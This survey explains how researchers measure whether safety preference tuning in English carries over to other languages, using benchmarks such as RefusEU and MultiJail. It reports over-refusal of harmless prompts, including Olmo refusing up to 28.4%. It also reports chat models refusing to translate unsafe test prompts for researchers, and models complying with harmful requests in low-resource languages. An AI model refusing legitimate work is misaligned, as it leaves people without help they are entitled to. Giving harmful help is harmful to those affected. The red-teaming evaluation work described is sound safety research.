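# Benchmarks for Measuring Whether Preference Tuning Carries Over Across Languages

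## Preference tuning, languages and safety tests

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to favour answers that people, or other models, preferred to an alternative. Developers use it to make chat systems more helpful, adjust their tone and train them to refuse harmful requests. Most of the openly available data for this training is in English, but people use the finished systems in dozens of languages. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, to test whether the training carries over to languages such as Polish or Hausa.

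### How preference tuning works

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then runs on into gambling law, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

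Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same next-token training on a smaller, curated set of questions with good answers, so the model learns to reply as an assistant. Preference tuning usually follows and works on whole answers. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to imitate, while preference tuning gives it a better and a worse response, which also shows the model what to avoid.

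The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the annotators would prefer. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the language model can drift towards text that scores well without being good. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this penalty as part of the standard recipe.

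Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

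Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The quantity falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities in the frozen copy. The formula has no term for language, so if the pairs are all in English, any effect in Swahili must come through what the model's handling of the two languages has in common.

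Suppose a prompt asks for help defrauding an elderly relative. The preferred answer declines and perhaps suggests a legitimate way to get financial help, while the rejected answer complies. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset of such pairs, with more than 4,000 for each of 12 European languages. In RefusEU, the preferred answer to an unsafe prompt is always a refusal, but safety pairs don't have to contain refusals. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses pairs of continuations of the same text, one toxic and one not.

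The "preferred" answer in a pair is only the one judged better than the other, so both may be wrong. The label may also be doubtful. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five popular open DPO datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded choice for only 70 to 80% of pairs.

### Why most of the data is in English

Djuhera and colleagues also found that most of the five datasets are 96 to 99% English. The exception, TuluDPO, is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German. These figures cover only open data, since companies rarely disclose what they train on.

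Cost is probably a large part of the explanation. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as a small one. He adds that the most useful comparisons are between answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team can't buy one dataset and reuse it for years. Each additional language needs its own annotators and quality checks. Developers can save money by having a model judge the answers, sometimes against written principles, but that model must also be competent in the language.

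Some multilingual preference data is public, including a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. According to *mR3* (2025), the set spans 126 languages, with 52% of it in English and 10% in Polish, the next largest. The same paper lists HelpSteer3-Preference, which has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in 13 languages. *CAPO* (2025) criticizes other groups for keeping their multilingual sets private.

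Coverage looks thinner for safety. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English.

### Why tuning in one language might change another

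Transfer, in this field, means the change that tuning in one language causes in a model's behaviour in another. Transfer would be hard to explain if models kept a separate mechanism for each language, but there is decent evidence that they share mechanisms across languages. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness active each time. Sharing increased with model size, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even when no single language dominates the training text, and that language-specific processing is concentrated in the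 later layers, which produce the output.

This could plausibly explain how preference tuning transfers across languages. If the same neurons respond to toxic text in English and Spanish, English training that makes those neurons less active should make them less active for Spanish too. Li and colleagues report this mechanism in the models they tuned.

The sharing is partial, however. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the match between two languages depended on how similar they are, how many tokens they share and how much training text the model had. Low-resource languages have little text available for training, and they are often at a disadvantage on the other two factors as well. A widely written language can also be scarce in a particular model's training data. Chinese made up 0.13% of the pretraining text of Meta's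 Llama 2, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024).

Safety behaviour seems to follow the same pattern. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified a set of safety-related neurons for each language and measured how much the sets overlapped (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). The sets for high-resource languages overlapped considerably with one another. Those for low-resource languages overlapped less, both with the high-resource sets and with one another. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that languages sharing more of their safety pathways with high-resource languages were safer to begin with.

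A model may also represent the meaning of a request well enough without treating it as something to refuse. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in English also appears when the requests are in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. They found little of it in most combinations of model and language. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study measured internal states, so it doesn't by itself establish how often those models would comply with harmful requests.

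Some harms are also unlikely to appear in English data. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker sees as having given up their own culture. An annotator who knows only the fruit would label a sentence containing the insult harmless. Other harms depend on local institutions, platforms or laws. In a systematic review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) attribute safety gaps in these languages to a combination of uneven pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers, weak transfer of safety representations, and evaluation that pays little attention to culture.

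These causes should affect test results differently. Too little training text should hurt a model on nearly every prompt in the language, including plain translations from English, while missing local knowledge should hurt it mainly on prompts with local content. A benchmark without such prompts can't detect missing local knowledge.

### One prompt through a benchmark

A safety benchmark has prompts, a procedure for collecting answers, a judge and a score. RefusEU's test set has 1,400 prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 categories of harm. The tester sends the model a prompt, such as a Latvian one from the fraud category, and records the answer. The model may refuse, give some or all of the help requested, or produce an irrelevant or incoherent answer, which is called non-engagement. Non-engagement is harmless, but it does not show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

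Next the judge labels the answer safe or unsafe. A judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two classifiers, Llama-Guard-3-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen, and where the two disagreed, the language model GPT-4o-mini settled the label. The labels then go into the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of unsafe answers}}{\text{number of harmful requests}} \times 100\%$$

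Lower is safer. Despite the name, researchers also use ASR for plain requests with no trick in them. Suppose a model gives 28 unsafe answers to the 1,400 English prompts and 126 to the 1,400 Latvian ones. Its ASR is 2% in English and 9% in Latvian, and the language gap, the difference between its score in one language and its score in a reference language, is 7 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

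A model that produced gibberish in Latvian would get an excellent ASR score, and so would one that refused everything. Careful studies therefore also measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and language consistency (the share of answers in the language of the prompt).

### Where the prompts come from

Parallel prompts express the same requests in several languages. They let a tester compare the answers item by item, and help the tester attribute a gap to language rather than to differences in the requests. Translation is the obvious way to produce them.

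An English prompt might ask for help with tax evasion and name the US Internal Revenue Service. A translated prompt in Swahili keeps that agency and any other American references. A localised prompt (some papers say "transcreated") keeps the intent but replaces those references with local ones, so a version for Kenya would name the Kenya Revenue Authority. A natively written prompt is composed in the target language, with no English original. For example, someone in Nairobi might write one in Swahili about a mobile-money scam that an American test writer would be unlikely to think of.

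Translated prompts make the cleanest comparison, but they inherit the harms of their English source, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced an early translated benchmark called XSafety, had already acknowledged that a translated sentence may not represent the harm in another culture. Natively written prompts may be much closer to what local users ask, but they have no English counterpart, so a higher ASR in Swahili could mean either that the model is weaker in Swahili or that the Swahili prompts are harder. Localised prompts fall in between. Each still has an original to compare it with, but changing the institution it mentions can change how serious or familiar the request is.

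### Harmlessness and values

Most of these tests measure harmlessness and assume that each prompt has one right kind of response. If a model should refuse to help with fraud in English, it should refuse in Latvian too, and any gap between the languages counts as a failure.

The assumption is weaker for value behaviour, meaning the moral and social views that a model's answers express. People in every country disagree about whether adult children owe their parents a home in old age, for example, and the balance of opinion differs between countries. If a model leans one way in English and the other way in Hindi, researchers can't tell from the gap alone whether English values failed to transfer or the model is reflecting a real difference between speakers. Preference data does not remove this difficulty. Lambert notes that, under well-known impossibility results in social choice theory, no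 method of combining people's preferences satisfies every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

The boundary between the two is blurred. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, takes its categories from 17 regional sources of AI regulation, on the grounds that local rules and norms define what is unsafe. A request can then be acceptable in one jurisdiction but not in another, so identical behaviour everywhere would be the wrong target even for a safety test.

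### The disagreement over transfer

Studies of English preference tuning reach conflicting conclusions. Li and colleagues found that tuning on English pairs alone made models less toxic in many languages, and *IndoPref* (2025) cites other work with strong transfer between languages. But Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that English-only tuning is insufficient for safety in other languages, and *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. Yong and colleagues describe the split as a difference between behaviours, since detoxification seems to transfer but refusal training often does not. The studies also cover different languages, use different kinds of prompt and measure different things, so the conflicting conclusions could both be right about what was measured. Some studies score the toxicity of a model's continuations of text,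 while others count unsafe answers to direct requests. Oppong and colleagues object that the favourable evidence relies heavily on literal translations and on languages with moderate to high resources.

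## Comparing behaviour before and after tuning

GPT-4 looked much less safe in low-resource languages than in widely used ones when Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sent it machine-translated harmful requests. Leaving irrelevant answers aside, 0 to 2% of its answers were harmful in each of nine widely used languages, such as Chinese and Turkish, compared with 25 to 38% in each of nine low-resource languages, such as Hausa and Urdu.

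These figures aren't enough to establish that safety training in English failed to carry over to Hausa, although they look like evidence of it. Outsiders don't know how GPT-4 behaved in either language before its safety training, or which languages that training covered. A model with a harmful rate of 32% in Hausa could have started at 35% and barely changed, or started at 90% and improved a great deal.

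Nearly equal scores are just as ambiguous, because tuning may have changed one language more than the other. In an experiment described below, tuning a model only on English pairs reduced its ASR from 49.80% to 1.40% in German and from 74.15% to 1.36% in Portuguese, so it removed many more unsafe answers in Portuguese. A finished model's gap score is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy it, but it doesn't measure transfer.

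### How the design works

To measure transfer, a tester needs a model that can be tuned further and preference data in a known language. The tester runs the benchmark in every language of interest, tunes the model on, say, English pairs, and runs the same prompts again with the same settings and judge.

Comparing each language with its own results before tuning removes some problems that affect comparisons of finished models. If the Latvian prompts happen to be harder than the English ones, they are equally hard before and after tuning. This matters for RefusEU because Krasnodębska and colleagues generated its test prompts separately in each language from the same harm categories, rather than translating them. Some judge errors also matter less. If a judge misses half of all unsafe Latvian answers, the measured rate of unsafe answers is halved both before and after tuning, so the proportional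 fall stays about the same, although the fall in percentage points will be too small.

The comparison requires knowing the tuning data as well as having the original base model, and the data should contain little besides the behaviour under test. Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, but Shen and colleagues note that it did not disclose the languages of its safety data. Li and colleagues used only pairs about toxicity, because a broad preference dataset could also change a model's tone, length or helpfulness. Even then, some of the change might come from further training of any kind. A control run on English pairs unrelated to safety would help rule that out.

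### Calculating the change

Let $A_\ell^{0}$ be the ASR in language $\ell$ before tuning and $A_\ell^{1}$ the ASR after it. The absolute reduction is the fall in percentage points:

$$D_\ell = A_\ell^{0} - A_\ell^{1}$$

The relative reduction is the share of the original unsafe answers that disappeared:

$$R_\ell = \frac{A_\ell^{0} - A_\ell^{1}}{A_\ell^{0}}$$

When the tuning data is in English, the ratio to English expresses the improvement in another language as a fraction of the improvement in English:

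$$Q_\ell = \frac{D_\ell}{D_{\text{en}}}$$

A value of 1 means the language gained as many points as English did. The ratio can also use relative reductions, $R_\ell / R_{\text{en}}$, so a paper should state which version it reports.

Difference-in-differences subtracts one improvement from the other:

$$\Delta_\ell = D_{\text{en}} - D_\ell = (A_\ell^{1} - A_{\text{en}}^{1}) - (A_\ell^{0} - A_{\text{en}}^{0})$$

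The difference-in-differences is the language gap after tuning minus the language gap before it, so a positive value means that tuning helped English more. Economists use the same term for a comparison between a treated group and an untreated one. Here English is the treated language, and the result measures how unevenly tuning worked, not whether it worked at all.

The measures can give conflicting results, as one of the RefusEU experiments shows. Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO on 2,889 English pairs to tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no working refusals.

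| Language | ASR before | ASR after | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction | Ratio to English | Difference-in-differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.14% | 0.05% | 81.09 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0 |
| German | 49.80% | 1.40% | 48.40 | 97.2% | 0.60 | 32.69 |
| Slovenian | 73.29% | 19.80% | 53.49 | 73.0% | 0.66 | 27.60 |

The tuned model gives unsafe answers about 14 times as often in Slovenian as in German. Yet transfer to Slovenian looks better on three measures, with a larger absolute reduction, a higher ratio to English and a smaller difference-in-differences. German's rate of unsafe answers started at 49.80%, so it could not have fallen by more than 49.80 points. The relative reduction accounts for the starting rate and puts German well ahead, as does the ratio to English when it is calculated from relative reductions (0.97 for German, 0.73 for Slovenian).

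The low starting point for German may be a little misleading. The same starting model wrote the rejected answers in the training pairs. A reviewer checked 100 of these answers in each language and found that 93 were dangerous in English but only 57 in German. Many of the German answers did not address the question. The model seems to have been worse at giving harmful help in German, which is different from refusing to give it.

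Relative reduction can mislead when the starting rate is low. On 1,400 prompts, a fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but a difference of only 14 answers. The safest practice is to report the rates before and after tuning for every language, and to use relative reduction as the main summary where the starting rates are high.

### Early results on toxic text

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested six models before and after English-only tuning. The models, which are small and old by current standards, had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were tuned on 24,576 pairs of English continuations. The researchers tested them in 17 languages using RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. Professional translators translated some of the prompts from English, and writers composed others for a particular language.

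For every prompt, each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated their toxicity. Before tuning, mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, had a 46.8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. After tuning, the chance was 3.9%, a relative reduction of 92%. These figures are averages over the 17 languages and five repeated training runs.

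This score is much stricter than the ASR for a single answer. If every continuation were independently and equally likely to be toxic, a score of 46.8% would correspond to about a 2.5% chance per continuation, and 3.9% to about 0.16%. This is only a rough conversion, because real prompts differ in how provocative they are. A 43-point change in this score is therefore not equivalent to a 43-point change in ASR.

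The other models also improved, though less. The smaller version of BLOOM, another multilingual model, had a relative reduction of 86%, and the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had reductions of 59 to 71%. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger models improved less because of the training method rather than size, since they adjusted fewer than 2% of the parameters in those models but all of them in the small ones.

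Transfer was also uneven across languages. Hindi, Korean and Czech had the smallest reductions in toxicity level, measured on the most toxic of the 25 continuations. To explain this, Li and colleagues took 200 prompts available in every language and tested how well they could match each one to its English version using only mGPT's internal representations. Languages with better matching had larger reductions, with a correlation of 0.73. Germanic and Romance languages, including Spanish, Dutch and German, ranked highest. The lowest-ranked languages were less similar to English and had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language similarity from that of data quantity.

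The choice of languages depended on Perspective API, which covers only those with moderate to high resources. The experiment therefore does not show whether English tuning would have made text in Hausa or Zulu less toxic.

### Early results on harmful requests

A few months earlier, Shen and colleagues had published a less encouraging result. They tested Llama 2 7B on harmful requests in five widely used languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. Their harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among all harmful answers and refusals, excluding irrelevant answers.

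| Model | Harmful rate, widely used languages | Harmful rate, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was only 3 points worse in low-resource languages, so most of the later gap appeared during tuning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in widely used languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. For Meta's chat version the falls were 41.8 and 23.4 points. (The paper prints somewhat larger reductions for the widely used languages, but they don't match its own before-and-after rates.)

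Shen and colleagues translated their training data into every test language for the supervised and RLHF runs, and Meta has not disclosed its data. The rows in the table therefore don't isolate transfer from English, although researchers often cite this study as evidence against it. In the translated runs, the low-resource languages gained little even from training data in those languages, which is arguably worse than failed transfer. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining, but poor machine translation of the training data could also have contributed.

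They also fine-tuned on single languages. Training on a widely used language helped only other widely used languages, and training on a low-resource language helped neither group. This is direct evidence on transfer, but from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning.

The result depends heavily on which model counts as "before". According to the paper, RLHF started from the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Compared with that model, RLHF raised the harmful rate from 57.4% to 66.0% in widely used languages and from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource ones. Supervised fine-tuning produced the improvement over the base model, and RLHF undid part of it.

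The choice of denominator also affects the comparison. In the widely used languages, the base model gave a relevant answer to only 33.0% of requests, while Meta's chat version gave one to 90.8%. Multiplying these averages by the harmful rates gives a rough attack success rate (ASR) over all requests, which rises from about 26% for the base model to about 32% for the chat version. In low-resource languages, it rises from about 20% to 21%. Meta's tuning made the model's relevant answers much more likely to be refusals, but it also made the model give relevant answers to many more requests. A single safety score is probably not enough for a study that starts from a base model.

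### RefusEU's four training mixes

Krasnodębska and colleagues published a more systematic experiment in June 2026. They used DPO on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared four mixes of RefusEU's 12 languages. The starting models had no working refusals in any language, so every language had plenty of room to improve. However, most developers start from a model that is already partly safe, and transfer might be different in that case.

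The table gives average ASR over the 12 languages, together with language consistency for the smaller model. The last column covers only the six languages the paper classifies as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: ASR | 8B: language consistency | 70B: ASR | 70B: ASR, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.38% | 91% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
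| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52% | 68% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 82% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 69% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 71% | 2.01% | 2.86% |

In the results of Krasnodębska and colleagues, balanced training gave the lowest ASR only for the 70B model, although they write that it did so at both sizes. At 8B, it had the highest ASR of the four mixes, and English-only training had a lower ASR with a twelfth of the data. The mixes differed much less on two toxicity benchmarks.

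English pairs alone removed 96% of unsafe answers at 8B and 92% at 70B, so most of the effect transferred. The remaining unsafe answers were concentrated in a few languages. At 70B, English-only training left ASR at 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian, while balanced training brought every language below 1.5%. Meta's ordinary chat version of the 70B model averages 4.42% in the six low-resource languages, about half the rate after English-only training. The paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore seems fair for a developer who wants to serve Slovenian speakers.

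It's less clear that the variety of languages explains the advantage of balanced training at 70B, because the balanced mix also had 12 times as many pairs. A run with 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages would separate the effect of language variety from the effect of having more pairs, but none of the four mixes has this design.

Transfer also works in the other direction. Without any English pairs, the 70B model's ASR in English fell from 81.14 to 2.36%.

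### Training in one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tuned the 8B model separately on each of the 12 languages and tested each resulting model in all 12, which produced 144 scores. The table below shows a selection of these scores, with training languages as rows, test languages as columns and ASR in per cent.

| Trained on | English | French | Polish | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian |
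|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 74.71 | 49.71 | 78.96 | 58.79 | 62.14 | 41.93 | 53.89 |
| English | 0.94 | 4.29 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3.63 | 3.41 | 6.16 |
| French | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.09 | 7.30 |
| Polish | 12.00 | 6.29 | 3.43 | 5.60 | 8.51 | 14.71 | 19.64 |
| Czech | 10.50 | 6.50 | 3.88 | 1.24 | 6.10 | 16.11 | 18.82 |
| Slovak | 17.64 | 7.14 | 12.75 | 4.61 | 5.00 | 16.57 | 17.54 |
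| Lithuanian | 26.57 | 8.79 | 20.32 | 15.11 | 12.32 | 4.96 | 13.79 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 12.29 | 33.00 | 23.89 | 18.39 | 18.04 | 8.07 |

Transfer is asymmetric. English training removed 89% of unsafe answers in Latvian, but Latvian training removed only 53% of unsafe answers in English. Across all 12 test languages, the English-trained model had the lowest average ASR (2.52%) and the Latvian-trained model had the highest (about 21%).

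English training lowered the ASR more than training in the test language did for seven of the 11 other languages: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian. The gap was largest for Portuguese, where the ASR was 0.36% after English training and 4.86% after Portuguese training. The rejected answers in the English training pairs were more reliably dangerous than those in most of the other languages, which may have helped by sharpening the contrast with the refusals. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since there was only one run per language.

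Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. They point out that the two languages in each pair have similar scores whichever language the model was trained on. This suggests that related languages respond similarly to training, but it doesn't show that training on one is the best choice for the other. For Czech, where lower scores are better, training on French (1.85%) or English (2.41%) worked better than training on Slovak (4.61%) or Polish (5.60%). For Spanish, English (0.43%) worked better than Portuguese (2.07%).

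Relatedness seems to matter when English and French are excluded. Slovak and Polish were much better sources for Czech than Lithuanian or Latvian. The pattern is less consistent for the two Baltic languages. Lithuanian was the best source for Latvian apart from English, French and Latvian itself, but Latvian was one of the worst sources for Lithuanian.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

The 8B models had a low ASR, but after English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the language of the prompt. Language consistency fell from 88.1% to 44.6% in German, 82.1% to 40.8% in Czech, 73.8% to 23.4% in Slovak and 87.1% to 43.7% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe these drops as nearly 40%, but they range from 41 to 50 percentage points.

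An ASR judge will rightly label a refusal in English as safe, but it's still a poor answer for someone who wrote in Slovak and may not read English. It may also lack the explanation or pointer to legitimate help that a good refusal offers. On Slovak prompts, the English-trained model had an ASR of only 3.63%, but at most 23.4% of its answers were refusals in Slovak.

Training on English refusals may teach a model to refuse in English, but this can't fully explain the results, because balanced training did no better on average, at 68% against 69%. Consistency in French fell from 97.9% to 22.3% even though the balanced mix included French. The model trained only on German pairs answered German prompts in German just 17.0% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this.

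Switching language may have contributed to the low ASR. Of the 12 single-language models, those trained on Italian and Portuguese answered Slovak prompts in Slovak most often (79% and 71% of answers) and also had the highest ASR in Slovak (25.32% and 23.71%). The French-trained model had the lowest ASR, 1.87%, but gave only 7.6% of its answers in Slovak. The Latvian-trained model was an exception and did badly on both measures. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to stay in the prompt's language can make it less safe.

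Finished models can behave the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an ASR below 2% in all 12 languages, the lowest of the open models in the paper. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, and its average language consistency was 17%.

At 70B, language consistency was close to 100% under every mix, except for Italian after balanced training (86.1%). This may help explain why English-only training left the larger model less safe than the smaller one in low-resource languages (9.06% against 3.29%). If the 8B model gave fewer unsafe Slovenian answers partly because it was not writing in Slovenian, the comparison overstates its safety.

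English-only training also damaged the 8B model's answers to ordinary requests, such as rephrasing a text. In the low-resource languages, the average correctness score given by a model judge fell from 2.05 to 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas after balanced training it was 1.71. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

### Languages absent from the tuning data

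English-only training is the strictest test of transfer, but a more practical question for developers who can tune in many languages is whether doing so also protects the languages they leave out. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested this with MSafeTemp, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. They took three models that had already been instruction-tuned by their developers, tuned them further in 44 languages, including English, and tested them in 60, so 16 of the test languages were absent from the study's tuning data. The test prompts are translated variants of HarmBench, an English set of harmful requests.

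| Model | Trained languages: ASR before and after | Unseen languages: ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% |

The unseen languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. For Llama, the relative reduction in ASR was 87% in the unseen languages and 88% in the trained ones. Olmo is another case where the absolute and relative formulas give different results. Its absolute reduction was nearly twice as large in the trained languages (21.5 points against 11.8), mainly because its ASR there was higher before tuning. Its relative reductions were much closer, at 88% in the trained languages and 78% in the unseen ones.

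Some of the unseen languages were an easy test. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, which were both in the tuning data, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Basque and Georgian were a harder test because neither has a close relative among the trained languages, but Apertus improved in both, from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian.

The averages also hide some failures. Apertus's ASR fell only from 12.4 to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1 to 6.9% in Hausa, although the tuning data included Swahili, a relative of Zulu. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the tuning data.

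Neuwinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning with DPO, and most of the reduction in ASR came from the supervised stage. Averaged over all non-English languages, supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's ASR from 15.9% to 1.7%, and DPO then raised it slightly, to 2.0%. DPO mainly reduced over-refusal. Llama refused 4.5% of harmless prompts at the start, 14.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 5.3% after DPO. Olmo's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning and fell only to 19.8% after DPO, so part of what carried over across languages in Olmo was a general tendency to refuse.

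The same study includes a publicly released model tuned on RefusEU. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, the model's average ASR outside English was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. The nine languages include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in RefusEU. The result could reflect excellent transfer or a model that refuses nearly everything, and only a test on harmless prompts in the same languages would distinguish the two.

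Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, obtained more mixed results with fewer training languages. They tuned models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those four languages and six others. With DPO, the average attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3 8B on MultiJail fell from 21.21% to 8.44%. It fell from 17.46% to 1.90% in Korean, which was not a training language, but only from 11.43% to 9.21% in Arabic, which was. In Swahili, ASR fell from 69.52% to 53.33% on MultiJail but rose from 65.20% to 68.20% on prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

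Their own method did much better than DPO in Swahili. It uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both the target language and English, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language. The student receives only the target-language request, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Nobody has to write or collect preferred answers. With the better of two versions, the Swahili ASR of Llama 3 8B on MultiJail fell to 4.13%, although the training data contained no Swahili. The model could evidently apply its English safety behaviour in Swahili, but most of that behaviour had not carried over after DPO.

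For Qwen 3 8B, the attack success rate in Swahili was 94.92% both before and after DPO. Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, and Qwen writes poor Swahili, so this rate does not mean that the model helps with nearly every harmful request in the language. With one version of the new method, the rate was 63.81%, of which 57.14 points were invalid answers and 6.67 points were unsafe ones.

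## Choosing translated prompts

Researchers usually make a parallel set by translating harmful prompts from one language into the others. Inaccurate translations and badly chosen source prompts undermine the comparison between languages. MultiJail, which both Neuwinger and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used in the experiments above, contains some poor translations and some requests that don't seem harmful.

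### How researchers build a parallel set

The choice of source prompts can change the measured gap in unsafe answers between high- and low-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot study of 15 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, all designed to get past a model's safeguards. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The full benchmark, MultiJail, added 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a public collection of people's attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model. With all 315 prompts, ChatGPT's rates were 4.34% in high-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource ones, which reduced the gap from about 44 points to about 11. The pilot also covered more languages and used machine translation, so the prompts may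 not explain the whole difference.

Another risk of well-known prompts is that models may already have trained on them. XSafety, the benchmark in *All Languages Matter*, leaves out the OpenAI and Anthropic datasets for this reason. Such training could seriously distort a study of transfer. If a model's English tuning data included the English originals, its English score would reflect requests it had seen before, and the gap would look larger than on new requests. XSafety instead takes 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese benchmark, so most of its English prompts are translations too. When English is the reference language, errors in those translations affect every gap.

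Chat models are unreliable translators of harmful text. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the M-ALERT benchmark, found that some models tried to answer the prompts instead of translating them. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes another team that switched to a commercial translation service because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered it. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports that a translation model declined to translate some of the English prompts behind one of its source datasets. The prompts lost this way are probably the most blatant ones, so the English set will be harsher than the translated one unless the tester also removes their English originals.

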